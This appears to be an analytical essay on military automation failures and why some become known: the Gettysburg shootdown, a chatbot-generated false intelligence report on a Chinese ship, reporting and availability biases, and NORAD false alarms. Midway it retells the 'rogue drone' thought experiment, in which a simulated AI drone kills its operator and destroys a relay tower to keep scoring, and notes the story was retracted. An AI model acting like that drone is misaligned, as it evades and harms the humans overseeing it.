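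The first missile destroyed an F/A-18 fighter after its two crew members saw the missile turn toward them and ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, whose pilot kept a hand on the ejection handle. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The military immediately announced that it had lost the jet to friendly fire. It could hardly have hidden the loss, with wreckage and thousands of sailors nearby. Anyone trying to classify the incident in early 2025 therefore knew who had shot at whom and that nobody had died, but had little idea whether a computer had contributed to it.

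The evidence on that point came in December 2025, when the Navy released a 152-page investigation along with reports on other mishaps from the same deployment. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigators thought the shootdown entirely avoidable and found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment lay behind it. The details in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) make it a clear case of automation failure, though the machines were far from the only problem.

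A ship recognizes friendly aircraft partly by coded replies from their transponders and partly by a data link on which units share their positions. The cruiser's link had dropped out many times before the shootdown, and its identification display sometimes showed old data or failed to match a reply to the right track. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which of these functions were working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The radar plane overhead might have provided an independent check, but it was having radar trouble.

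People could still have prevented the incident. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes. A legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed that a supposed cruise missile was marked as a friendly aircraft. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The investigators held the commanding officer responsible for a decision that was wrong given the information available, and found that the crew had failed to help the captain regain an accurate understanding of the situation.

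By one account of the investigation report, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Most of those breakdowns don't count as automation failures here, because they led to no wrong action. But Navy officials told reporters that the identification problem existed "across the board", and more than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in these combat operations. After the shootdown, the Navy spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. If another crew mistook a friendly jet for a missile and realized its error before firing, the public would have had no reason to hear about it.

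Even with the official release, the Navy withheld the names and punishments of the people it said it had held accountable. One senior officer told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

### The Chinese ship

According to unnamed sources, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program in the Middle East. The report had circulated across the military. The public learned of the incident in September from a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

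Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) relays how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, so recipients may have had no easy way to see where the mistake came from.

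CNN had more sources for some parts of the story than for others. The extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attribute the plan to intercept the ship to four sources. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said that military planes were in the air. The most quoted claims, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", come from one person. Officials discovered the error just before the operation, when they looked more closely at the report.

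Four sources are much better than one, but they may have relied on the same briefing or colleagues. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. Without the chatbot's output and the underlying intercepts, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread a document or repeated an error already in the data.

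The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story publicly. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment to CNN. A defense official later told the Daily Beast that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats on any given day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The official could have said this whether or not the story was true, so it is weak evidence either way.

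Details began to change as soon as other outlets repeated the story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. In CNN's account, such an analyst had written the report, and other officials discovered the problem. The Jerusalem Post also attributes the claim that planes were in the air to two sources separate from those who described the boarding party, although one source had described both. These small errors make the analyst look like the safeguard and the evidence look more independent than it was.

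Four days after CNN's report, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) covered a letter from three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate the aborted operation and find out whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. The letter cites public reporting and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination, so it doesn't independently confirm CNN's report.

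If CNN's account is right, this was a near miss much like the Petrov alarm, in that a machine produced a false warning, people caught it, and nobody was hurt. Yet it became public within months, while the Petrov alarm took most of a decade. The United States has a freer press than the Soviet Union had, but the number of people involved probably mattered too. The false report had circulated widely, and a boarding party and aircrews were preparing to act on it. If a skeptical colleague had questioned the analyst's report before it left the office, the chatbot would have made the same error, but there would have been very little to leak.

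### Which failures come out

In September 1983, the Soviet air force mistakenly shot down a South Korean airliner. The shootdown killed foreigners, and the United States condemned the Soviet Union almost immediately. The Petrov alarm a few weeks later was another grave error by the same secretive state during the same tense period, but it killed nobody and remained secret until the early 1990s.

Deaths therefore strongly predict disclosure, and foreign deaths predict it even more strongly, because the responsible military can't order the victims' governments to keep quiet. The Gettysburg case suggests that a large physical loss in front of many witnesses can also lead to disclosure, even when everyone survives.

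A failure is more likely to become public when more people know about it. In a simplified case where *n* people know and each has an independent chance *p* of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, a failure known to five people has a 5 percent chance of coming out, and one known to 300 people has a 95 percent chance. Real failures are less likely to come out than this formula implies, because the same laws and loyalties keep everyone quiet. The Petrov alarm, for example, reached several levels of command and still stayed secret for years.

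This also biases which near misses become known. When someone catches an error early, other people don't become involved, so the public mostly hears about errors that were caught late. Last-minute rescues then look typical, even if most errors end when a single operator checks another source.

A government can also choose to disclose an incident. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket resembled an American missile. According to Forden, President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. No one had died in that case either. The Soviet Union apparently also had an accident in the 1970s resembling the American alarm of 1979, but the public record of it is little more than a brief mention in a Russian history.

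The failures most likely to stay hidden are those that hurt nobody and had few witnesses, particularly in secret systems. Missed interceptions like the one at Dhahran are also among the most likely to stay hidden, even though they can kill people.

A good reply to all this is that the gravest failures are the hardest to conceal, so the record may be nearly complete where it matters most. For airliners it probably is. When an airliner disappears, there is a passenger list, and the airline and families in several countries know it is missing. The Soviet Union, Iran and the forces in eastern Ukraine were secretive, but none of them could hide that a plane had come down. A study of how often air defenses destroy airliners by mistake can therefore start from a list with few gaps, which is true of almost no other military failure.

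The reply is weaker for deaths in war, because the public can learn of a death without learning its cause. Suppose that 95 percent of fatal automation failures become known as fatal incidents, and that investigators identify the part automation played in half of those. A list of known fatal automation failures would then contain fewer than half of the real ones. These percentages are invented, but the rate of identification is the greater concern. Even the number of deaths can be disputed. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Shaheen's office (2026) questioned the Pentagon's public reporting of American casualties in the war with Iran.

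The reply also depends on measuring severity by the harm that occurred. A false warning of nuclear attack ranks near the top when severity is measured by the harm that could have occurred. Neither the Petrov alarm nor the incident with the Chinese ship caused any deaths, so a list ranked by deaths would put both at the bottom.

The American strike at Minab, in Iran, is public, but its cause remains in doubt. The three senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data, but IANS notes that the material they released does not independently establish this. An inspector general with access to the platform's records might be able to settle the question, but it is disputed whether the Pentagon's inspector general can still do that kind of work freely. In November 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) demanded documents about Defense Secretary Pete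 Hegseth's overhaul of that office, quoting experts who called the overhaul an assault on oversight and whistleblowers.

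## Why a few cases are repeated, and what they can prove

Not every incident that becomes public becomes famous. The downing of flight PS752 was news around the world, yet only one of the seven works counted earlier uses it as a main example, while six use the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Psychologists have an explanation for why people remember and repeat some events and not others. Solid experiments support parts of it, but the best-known part has held up badly.

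### Famous names and causes of death

Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Availability* (1973) that ease of recall is usually a good guide to how common something is, because common things are easier to recall. But it misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

To show this, the two psychologists played people recorded lists of 39 names, one name every two seconds. Two of the four lists had 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. The other two had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 people wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

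The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. With 19 names against 20, a slight bias is enough to produce a wrong answer. The recall figures give a rough idea of the size, since famous names made up 49 percent of the lists and 59 percent of what people remembered. That shift is small compared with the one in the invented example of the two filters, where severe failures went from 1 percent of the total to 98 percent of the retold cases. If something similar happens to real military failures, most of the distortion comes from what gets published, before memory adds to it.

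In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested the same idea on real dangers instead of names on a tape, using 41 causes of death. They gave 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered some of the best-informed citizens in town. For each pair, people had to say which cause killed more Americans, and by what factor.

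Some answers were far off. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose strokes. On average, students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed 20 times as many. But people usually picked the right cause when it was at least twice as common as the other. Being well informed helped only a little. League members got 77 percent of the pairs right, and students got 71 percent.

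Lichtenstein and colleagues also tested whether a warning would help. They told 30 students that publicity and vividness had misled earlier participants, and asked them to avoid the same mistake. These students did no better than 22 others who got no warning. Strokes, for example, killed about 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the original students had guessed a factor of 106, and the students with the warning guessed 135.

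### What the news covers

Publicity was an obvious possible explanation. When Lichtenstein and colleagues checked 184 days of their local newspaper, they found no reports of deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23 percent fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic extended the check in 1979 to two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, reading alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that both papers had much the same bias. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. They also ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although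 diseases killed almost 100 times as many people.

After allowing for how many people each cause actually killed, Combs and Slovic found correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between people's estimates and the number of deaths each paper reported. These correlations are consistent with newspapers shaping beliefs, but Slovic and colleagues pointed out that editors could also be printing what their readers already think is important.

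The bias in coverage has continued in online news. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. It counts only articles that mentioned a cause several times, to exclude passing mentions. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 percent of the deaths in the comparison and 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together got more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed 16 people in the country that year. For 1999 to 2020, Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, which is more than 11,000 times as many articles per death.

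The three outlets differ in their politics but chose very similar things to cover. So a reader who checks one against another may take their agreement for confirmation, even though all three left out the same deaths.

The next step, from biased news to biased beliefs, is much weaker than people generally assume. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched the literature for repeats of the 1978 study and found only two, one German and one Swiss, that measured both news coverage and people's estimates. Dramatic deaths got more than their share of coverage in all three datasets, but people overestimated dramatic deaths and underestimated quiet ones only in the original. The combined data were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates as if it did. Pachur co-wrote both later studies, but most of the eight further datasets that covered only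 people's estimates also showed no such effect.

In all three datasets, the number of victims of each cause that people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates. People seem able to partly discount the news when they have better information.

Most people have only the famous cases to go on when they judge military automation. A policy writer may know someone with diabetes but probably doesn't know anyone whose radar has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile. People in the armed forces sometimes do. In 2003, two days after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. *Machine Failing* quotes a pilot who said afterward that the Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis". That pilot had at least a rough idea of how often the system made this error, which no one could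 learn from a list of shootdowns.

### Whether experts do any better

None of these experiments tested defense experts, so applying the results to people who write about military automation is an inference. It could fail because someone writing a report has months to search for cases, while the people in these experiments had to answer from memory.

The best support for the inference comes from an experiment about cars. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each one caused. The full diagram had six main causes and a category for all other problems. Some people saw a version without three of the main causes (the starting system, the ignition system and mischief). Based on the answers from people who saw the full diagram, removing these causes should have raised the share assigned to "all other problems"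 from about 8 percent to 47 percent, but it only doubled. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience and did almost as badly.

A set of famous failures is much like the shortened diagram. It includes radar operators misreading screens and batteries firing at friendly jets, but leaves out missed interceptions and errors that someone caught early. If defense experts are like the mechanics, they'll know in principle that the set is incomplete and still allow too little for what is missing. The analogy is limited, though, because the mechanics saw the shortened diagram only once and couldn't look anything up.

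The famous cases could also make people both overestimate how often automation leads to catastrophe, because they remember catastrophes, and underestimate how often it fails in smaller ways.

### How repetition feeds itself

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a social version of the same effect, which they called an availability cascade. It begins when an event catches people's attention and somebody makes a claim about it. Others who know little about the subject assume the speaker is informed and repeat the claim, and their repetition looks like further evidence. After a while some people go along with the claim because doubting it would make them look ignorant or callous. The talk makes the event easier to recall, so the danger seems more common, which produces more talk. Kuran and Sunstein added that activists and officials who understand this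 can start a cascade deliberately.

One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste. They argued that public alarm there was far greater than the evidence of harm justified.

Copying alone can make one case famous and leave an equally instructive one obscure. Suppose two incidents are equally instructive and each has one citation. Each new author picks a existing citation at random and cites the same incident, so an incident with twice as many citations is twice as likely to get the next one. After 18 more authors there are 20 citations, and every split from 1–19 to 19–1 is equally likely. The chance that one of the incidents has at least 15 of the 20 is 10 in 19, or 53 percent. If each author had flipped a coin instead, the chance would have been 3 percent.

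Authors have good reasons to reuse cases. Readers already know the Vincennes, so a writer can get to the argument sooner. More importantly, a case is only useful if somebody has investigated it, and the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns both have long public records. But these reasons can't be the whole explanation. Federal investigators published detailed accounts of Dhahran and the McCain collision, yet each is a main example in only one of the seven works. The Petrov alarm is a main example in two, although much of the story depends on one man's memory. Authors probably do some copying, but seven works are too few to show how much.

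### How cases change in the retelling

Kuran and Sunstein were concerned with beliefs that spread faster than the evidence for them. The Patriot shootdowns are different because nobody doubts that they happened, but the reported error rate has shifted. Hawley's 18 percent is based on two mistaken shootdowns in 11 engagements, while *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, or 25 percent. The third is the F-16 episode, in which the Patriot's radar locked on to the jet but the jet fired the missile. It was friendly fire, and the Patriot's error helped cause it, but a reader who sees "25 percent" will probably think that a quarter of the Patriot's shots were at friendly aircraft.

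A better-known story may never have happened. In it, an army trains a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them. The network sorts the original photographs perfectly but fails on new ones. Somebody notices that the photographers took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

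People have been telling this story since at least the early 1990s. In some versions the tank pictures are the sunny ones, and in others the network must distinguish American tanks from Soviet ones. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions but could not find a report of the original experiment. The lesson is still correct, because researchers have since documented networks that learned this kind of shortcut, for instance from hospital markings on X-rays. The story is therefore useful for explaining the problem, but it is not evidence that a military system ever had it and should not be included in a count of failures.

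The "rogue drone" of 2023 went from a conference talk to world news in about a week. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society meeting in London that May. According to the society's write-up, Hamilton described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When the programmers penalized it for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

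News outlets reported Hamilton's story as a test that the Air Force had run. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that one had taken place. Both had a reason to want the story dropped, but even without their denials it wouldn't meet the minimum for an incident, because it has no date, no named system and no record of a test.

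Both stories illustrate their point more neatly than real cases do. In each, the machine follows its instructions perfectly and does something awful or ridiculous, and the listener sees why at once, without needing an explanation of track numbers or radar modes. That simplicity probably helps the stories spread, and it is also a reason to check where they came from.

### The same ten shootdowns in three different worlds

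Checking the facts of a case doesn't solve the problem that it was chosen because it ended badly. In a well-known 1990 paper, the political scientist Barbara Geddes warned against choosing cases by their outcomes. Scholars had looked at fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments repressed organized labor, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at a wider set of developing countries, she found many that repressed labor and grew slowly, and the connection largely disappeared.

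The same thing can happen with military failures. Suppose investigators examine ten mistaken shootdowns and find that the crew had a confusing display in eight of them. It is tempting to conclude that confusing displays cause shootdowns. Whether they do depends on how common such displays were in encounters that ended well, which the ten cases can't reveal. Here are three invented possibilities, each with 10,000 encounters and the same ten shootdowns:

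| Encounters with a confusing display | Encounters with a clear display | Error rate, confusing | Error rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.4% | 0.025% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 9,600 | 400 | 0.083% | 0.5% |

Confusing displays make an error 16 times as likely in the first row, make no difference in the second, and make an error one-sixth as likely in the third. An investigator who studied only the shootdowns would write the same report for all three rows.

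Presumably every Aegis crew of the period lacked the rate-of-change indicator that the engineer Matt Jaffe had wanted, and only the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner. The missing indicator may still have mattered a great deal there, but it can't have been enough on its own to cause the shootdown.

A subtler form of the problem occurs within the case itself. Jaffe told *Machine Failing* that the managers at RCA had some valid objections: the display had little room, operators might get too much information, and the width of the radar beam could have made the calculation unreliable. Designers often reject features for reasons like these. After a disaster, investigators look for the rejected feature that would have prevented it, and they rarely hear about the hundreds whose absence did no harm.

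### What case studies are good for

People who want to know how automation fails can reasonably argue that they don't need a failure rate. Engineers corrected the Patriot's clock by understanding one fault, and they didn't need to know what fraction of batteries had missed a Scud. One well-documented failure proves that failures of that kind are possible, and it can refute the claim that a good crew will always catch the machine's errors. It may also reveal a cause that nobody would have thought to count. For example, only a close study of the Vincennes case would suggest that failure statistics should record reassigned track numbers.

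Rare disasters make this reply stronger. Nobody can wait for a statistically adequate number of accidental nuclear wars.

Some of the most influential work on accidents relies on cases in this way. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in. Perrow thought that no organization could fully manage both, because tight coupling calls for central control, so that everyone reacts at once, while complexity calls for people on the spot who understand the problem and can use their own judgment.

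The 1979 NORAD alarm fits this theory well. *Machine Failing*, citing a declassified Air Force history, describes a coincidence behind it. Training data got into the live system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. The last real messages were numbered 001 and the training data happened to start at 002, so the false messages apparently looked like the next in sequence. It is hard to imagine a safety review predicting this.

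Other scholars developed high reliability theory by studying organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as the crews of American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They attributed the low accident rate to habits that an organization can learn. People in these organizations defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. They study small failures closely and let authority move between the center and the front line as the situation requires.

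The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear forces because they seemed unlikely to support Perrow's theory. Everyone involved cared intensely about safety, and no accidental war had happened. Sagan still found many near misses in their records with the causes that Perrow described, so the theory passed a hard test. A case used this way doesn't need to be typical, and the test is stronger if the case is unusually safe.

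The political scientist Jeffrey Ding chose the cases in *Machine Failing* with a similar idea in mind. Earlier writers had attributed the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and the McCain collision to complexity or poor training, so these should be hard cases for a rival theory. They also involve different services, contractors and kinds of hazard. Ding also preferred software for weapons and navigation because scholars had studied it less than nuclear command systems, and because it resembles the systems in which armed forces may use AI.

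Ding's own theory is that the decisive errors occur years before the accident, in the way the military buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and its users first try it near the end. By then, changing the design is slow and expensive, so systems go into service with known problems unfixed.

All three theories can explain some part of almost any accident, so Ding looked for evidence that only one of them would predict. For the new theory, that would be a known danger that had little to do with complexity and that better training could not have removed. The Patriot shootdowns provide some evidence of this kind. Training exercises had already shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe, and a Defense Department task force wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had properly fixed the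 problem. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, but the Army neither corrected this nor included it in operator training.

Some of the evidence does not support Ding. The Patriot that shot down the US Navy jet was probably reacting to a false missile track, which could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. *Machine Failing* concedes that this fits Perrow's theory best. The McCain collision, however, counts against high reliability theory's claim that experienced people's freedom to work around procedures is a source of safety. The commander's use of backup mode was such a workaround, and it made the ship less safe.

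These conclusions are about what happened in particular accidents, so selecting cases by their outcome doesn't undermine them. In 2005, the task force was unsure whether the Patriot was typical of air-defense systems.

### The Kabul airlift as a contrast

Ding also added a successful case. In August 2021, the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The Air Force scheduled the flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles and has users try them throughout. The evacuation required far more flights than the tool could handle, and the tool began to load only intermittently. Liaison officers told the Kessel Run team what the planners needed, and the team made several repairs within 12 hours. In contrast, a contractor had started work in 2006 on an earlier replacement for the Air Force's planning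 software, using the waterfall method, and a decade later still had little contact with users.

Ding is right to respond to Geddes by adding a case without an accident, which few writers on military automation do. But one success can't prove much. Ding's four cases are three waterfall systems that had accidents and one system built in short cycles that did not. Testing whether the method matters would also require waterfall systems that worked well and systems built in short cycles that failed. There must be many waterfall systems that worked well, because most American military software of the past 50 years came from something like the waterfall method, and most of it has never killed anyone by mistake.

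The comparison is also uneven. A bad flight plan might leave a plane without a tanker and force it to land somewhere unwelcome, while a bad classification on a warship can lead to the destruction of an airliner within minutes. *Machine Failing* acknowledges this difference and adds that its evidence comes from a single mission. It also suggests that rapid updates may be a poor idea for nuclear command and control. The Navy is moving Aegis toward continuous updates, which may allow a much fairer comparison of the same weapon under two methods, as long as someone also records how much each version is used.

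### Claims that still need a rate

Case studies aren't enough to support a claim about how often something happens, and such claims can be easy to miss. Ding's main thesis, that accidents are *more likely* when users get involved late, is one of them. It compares two rates, and three accidents and an airlift provide neither rate. The cases make the thesis plausible by showing a way for late involvement to cause harm, but they don't show whether it doubles the risk or raises it by 1 percent.

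Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable also leaves out how often they happen. If a system has any fixed chance *p* of a disaster each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Disaster is therefore "inevitable" both for a system that fails once a century on average and for one that fails once in 10,000 years. Over 50 years, though, the first has a 39 percent chance of disaster and the second 0.5 percent. A government deciding whether to keep a system needs to know which of the two it has.

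A policy paper may describe the Patriot shootdowns accurately and then claim in passing that overtrust is *the main* danger of automation, or that the danger is growing. Supporting these claims would require comparing overtrust with other causes, or one period with another, and retelling the same case provides neither comparison. Even a large collection of disasters would not be enough, because it would leave out the encounters that ended well.

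*Machine Failing* maintains that its theory applies to other countries that rely on contractors, but all four of its cases are American because access to interviews and archives was limited. The fault in the Patriot's clock would affect any army that used the same software, but how soon a contractor hears from the soldiers who use its product depends on institutions, which may be quite different in Russia or China.

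## How often missile-warning systems raised false alarms

Missile warning offers the best comparison between famous incidents and official counts. Hart and Goldwater reported how often, in 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers conferred about a possible attack. The best-known American false alarms happened in the same period. Government memos declassified since then describe alarms that the senators left out, and differ from their report on a few points.

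### The alarm of November 9, 1979

NORAD was testing new software that day. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was supposed to simulate a world war on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. The simulation somehow reached the live displays, and the system automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what happened next in a report to President Carter. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the report to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The staff could not tell at once that the attack was simulated, so they started the procedures for a mass raid, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon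 convened a Threat Assessment Conference. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the mismatch within a minute.

Brown wrote that the conference had dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The short historical note *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, so the two accounts may cover slightly different intervals.

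According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD launched ten fighters anyway. The president's airborne command post, a Boeing 747 converted for directing a nuclear war, also took off, without the president aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved.

The most dramatic story about this alarm is second-hand. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Odom called a third time to say it was a false alarm, one minute before Brzezinski was going to phone Carter. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which fits the November 1979 alarm. But the hour fits the alarm of June 3, 1980 at least as well, since that one began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, so the story may combine the two.

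Nobody has fully explained the cause. Reporters heard that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, repeats that version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion, because the false attack came from test software and crossed into the live display for unknown reasons. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

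Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data got into the live system twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that on March 5 a computer at a radar site still under test mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day an operator in Australia sent out test data as real by setting a switch wrongly. The participants in the second test had received 72 hours' notice and recognized the error immediately. No forces reacted to either error.

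### Three episodes from one faulty chip

The false warnings of 1980 came from a small computer at NORAD that prepared messages for the other command posts. Brown described them in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo to Carter. On May 28, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and then cleared, too quickly for anyone to act. The second episode, on June 3, lasted half an hour:

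| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference |
| Shortly afterward | The Pentagon's display shows 220 missiles that have all supposedly landed already, and the duty officer convenes a Threat Assessment Conference |
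| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

All these numbers consist of 2s and 0s because of the chip's stray 2s. NORAD's own screens showed no attack because their data took a different route. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the others, so when Strategic Air Command called to ask about the missiles, NORAD's staff did not know what the caller was seeing.

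Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts were already convinced the data were false when the Pentagon officer convened the Threat Assessment Conference. The officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening the conference also triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed in the air for several hours.

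*3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), reports that before NORAD reproduced the fault on June 6, it installed a software trap to catch bad messages. The trap failed, and Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles. This time the officers held only a Missile Display Conference, and the bomber crews' alert ended after 17 minutes.

The Pentagon attributed these false alarms to a 46-cent chip, but Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

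### What the conference totals count

A Missile Display Conference, the lowest of the three levels, ends when NORAD's commander decides whether the data show a threat. The top level, which would include the president, is called a Missile Attack Conference. These are Hart and Goldwater's totals:

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
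| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat Assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum of the first two rows, 3,850, overstates the number of false alarms because it includes routine conferences, which were part of the system's normal work. These dealt with sensors that had picked up a real physical event, such as a launch that threatened nobody, or with sensors that NORAD had moved or adjusted. The routine total rose from about four a day in 1979 to twelve a day in early 1980, and the senators don't explain why. More Soviet test launches, more adjustments or a more sensitive detector could each have raised the total without any increase in failures.

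The 147 conferences about possible threats come closer to a count of false alarms, but they include real launches that officers had to evaluate before ruling out an attack. The totals also miss some failures, such as the six-second display of May 28, a computer fault that ended too soon for anyone to hold a conference.

The famous alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 account for two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences. The other two have been public since the Senate report of October 1980 but get much less attention.

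One false alarm began at 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom was on the emergency call, wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Strictly, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a different emergency call to include Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer held off because no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed.

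The other was the response to the Soviet training launch of March 1980, when the predicted landing area for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The president's airborne command post had already begun to roll.

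Sources disagree even on the number of Threat Assessment Conferences. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five for the period, but it probably includes the June 6, 1980 episode by mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that the episode did not reach that level, and both Brown's memo and NORAD's talking paper mention only a Missile Display Conference.

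### Computer faults and ambiguous detections

The documents give enough detail to sort nine episodes by cause. The list begins in 1978 because *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), a memo, reported a seven-minute Threat Assessment Conference over a computer error at PARCS, a radar that tracked missiles late in their flight.

| Date | Source of the warning | Highest conference |
|---|---|---|
| June 21, 1978 | Computer error at a radar | Threat Assessment |
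| October 3, 1979 | Radar track of uncertain origin | Threat Assessment |
| November 9, 1979 | Test data | Threat Assessment |
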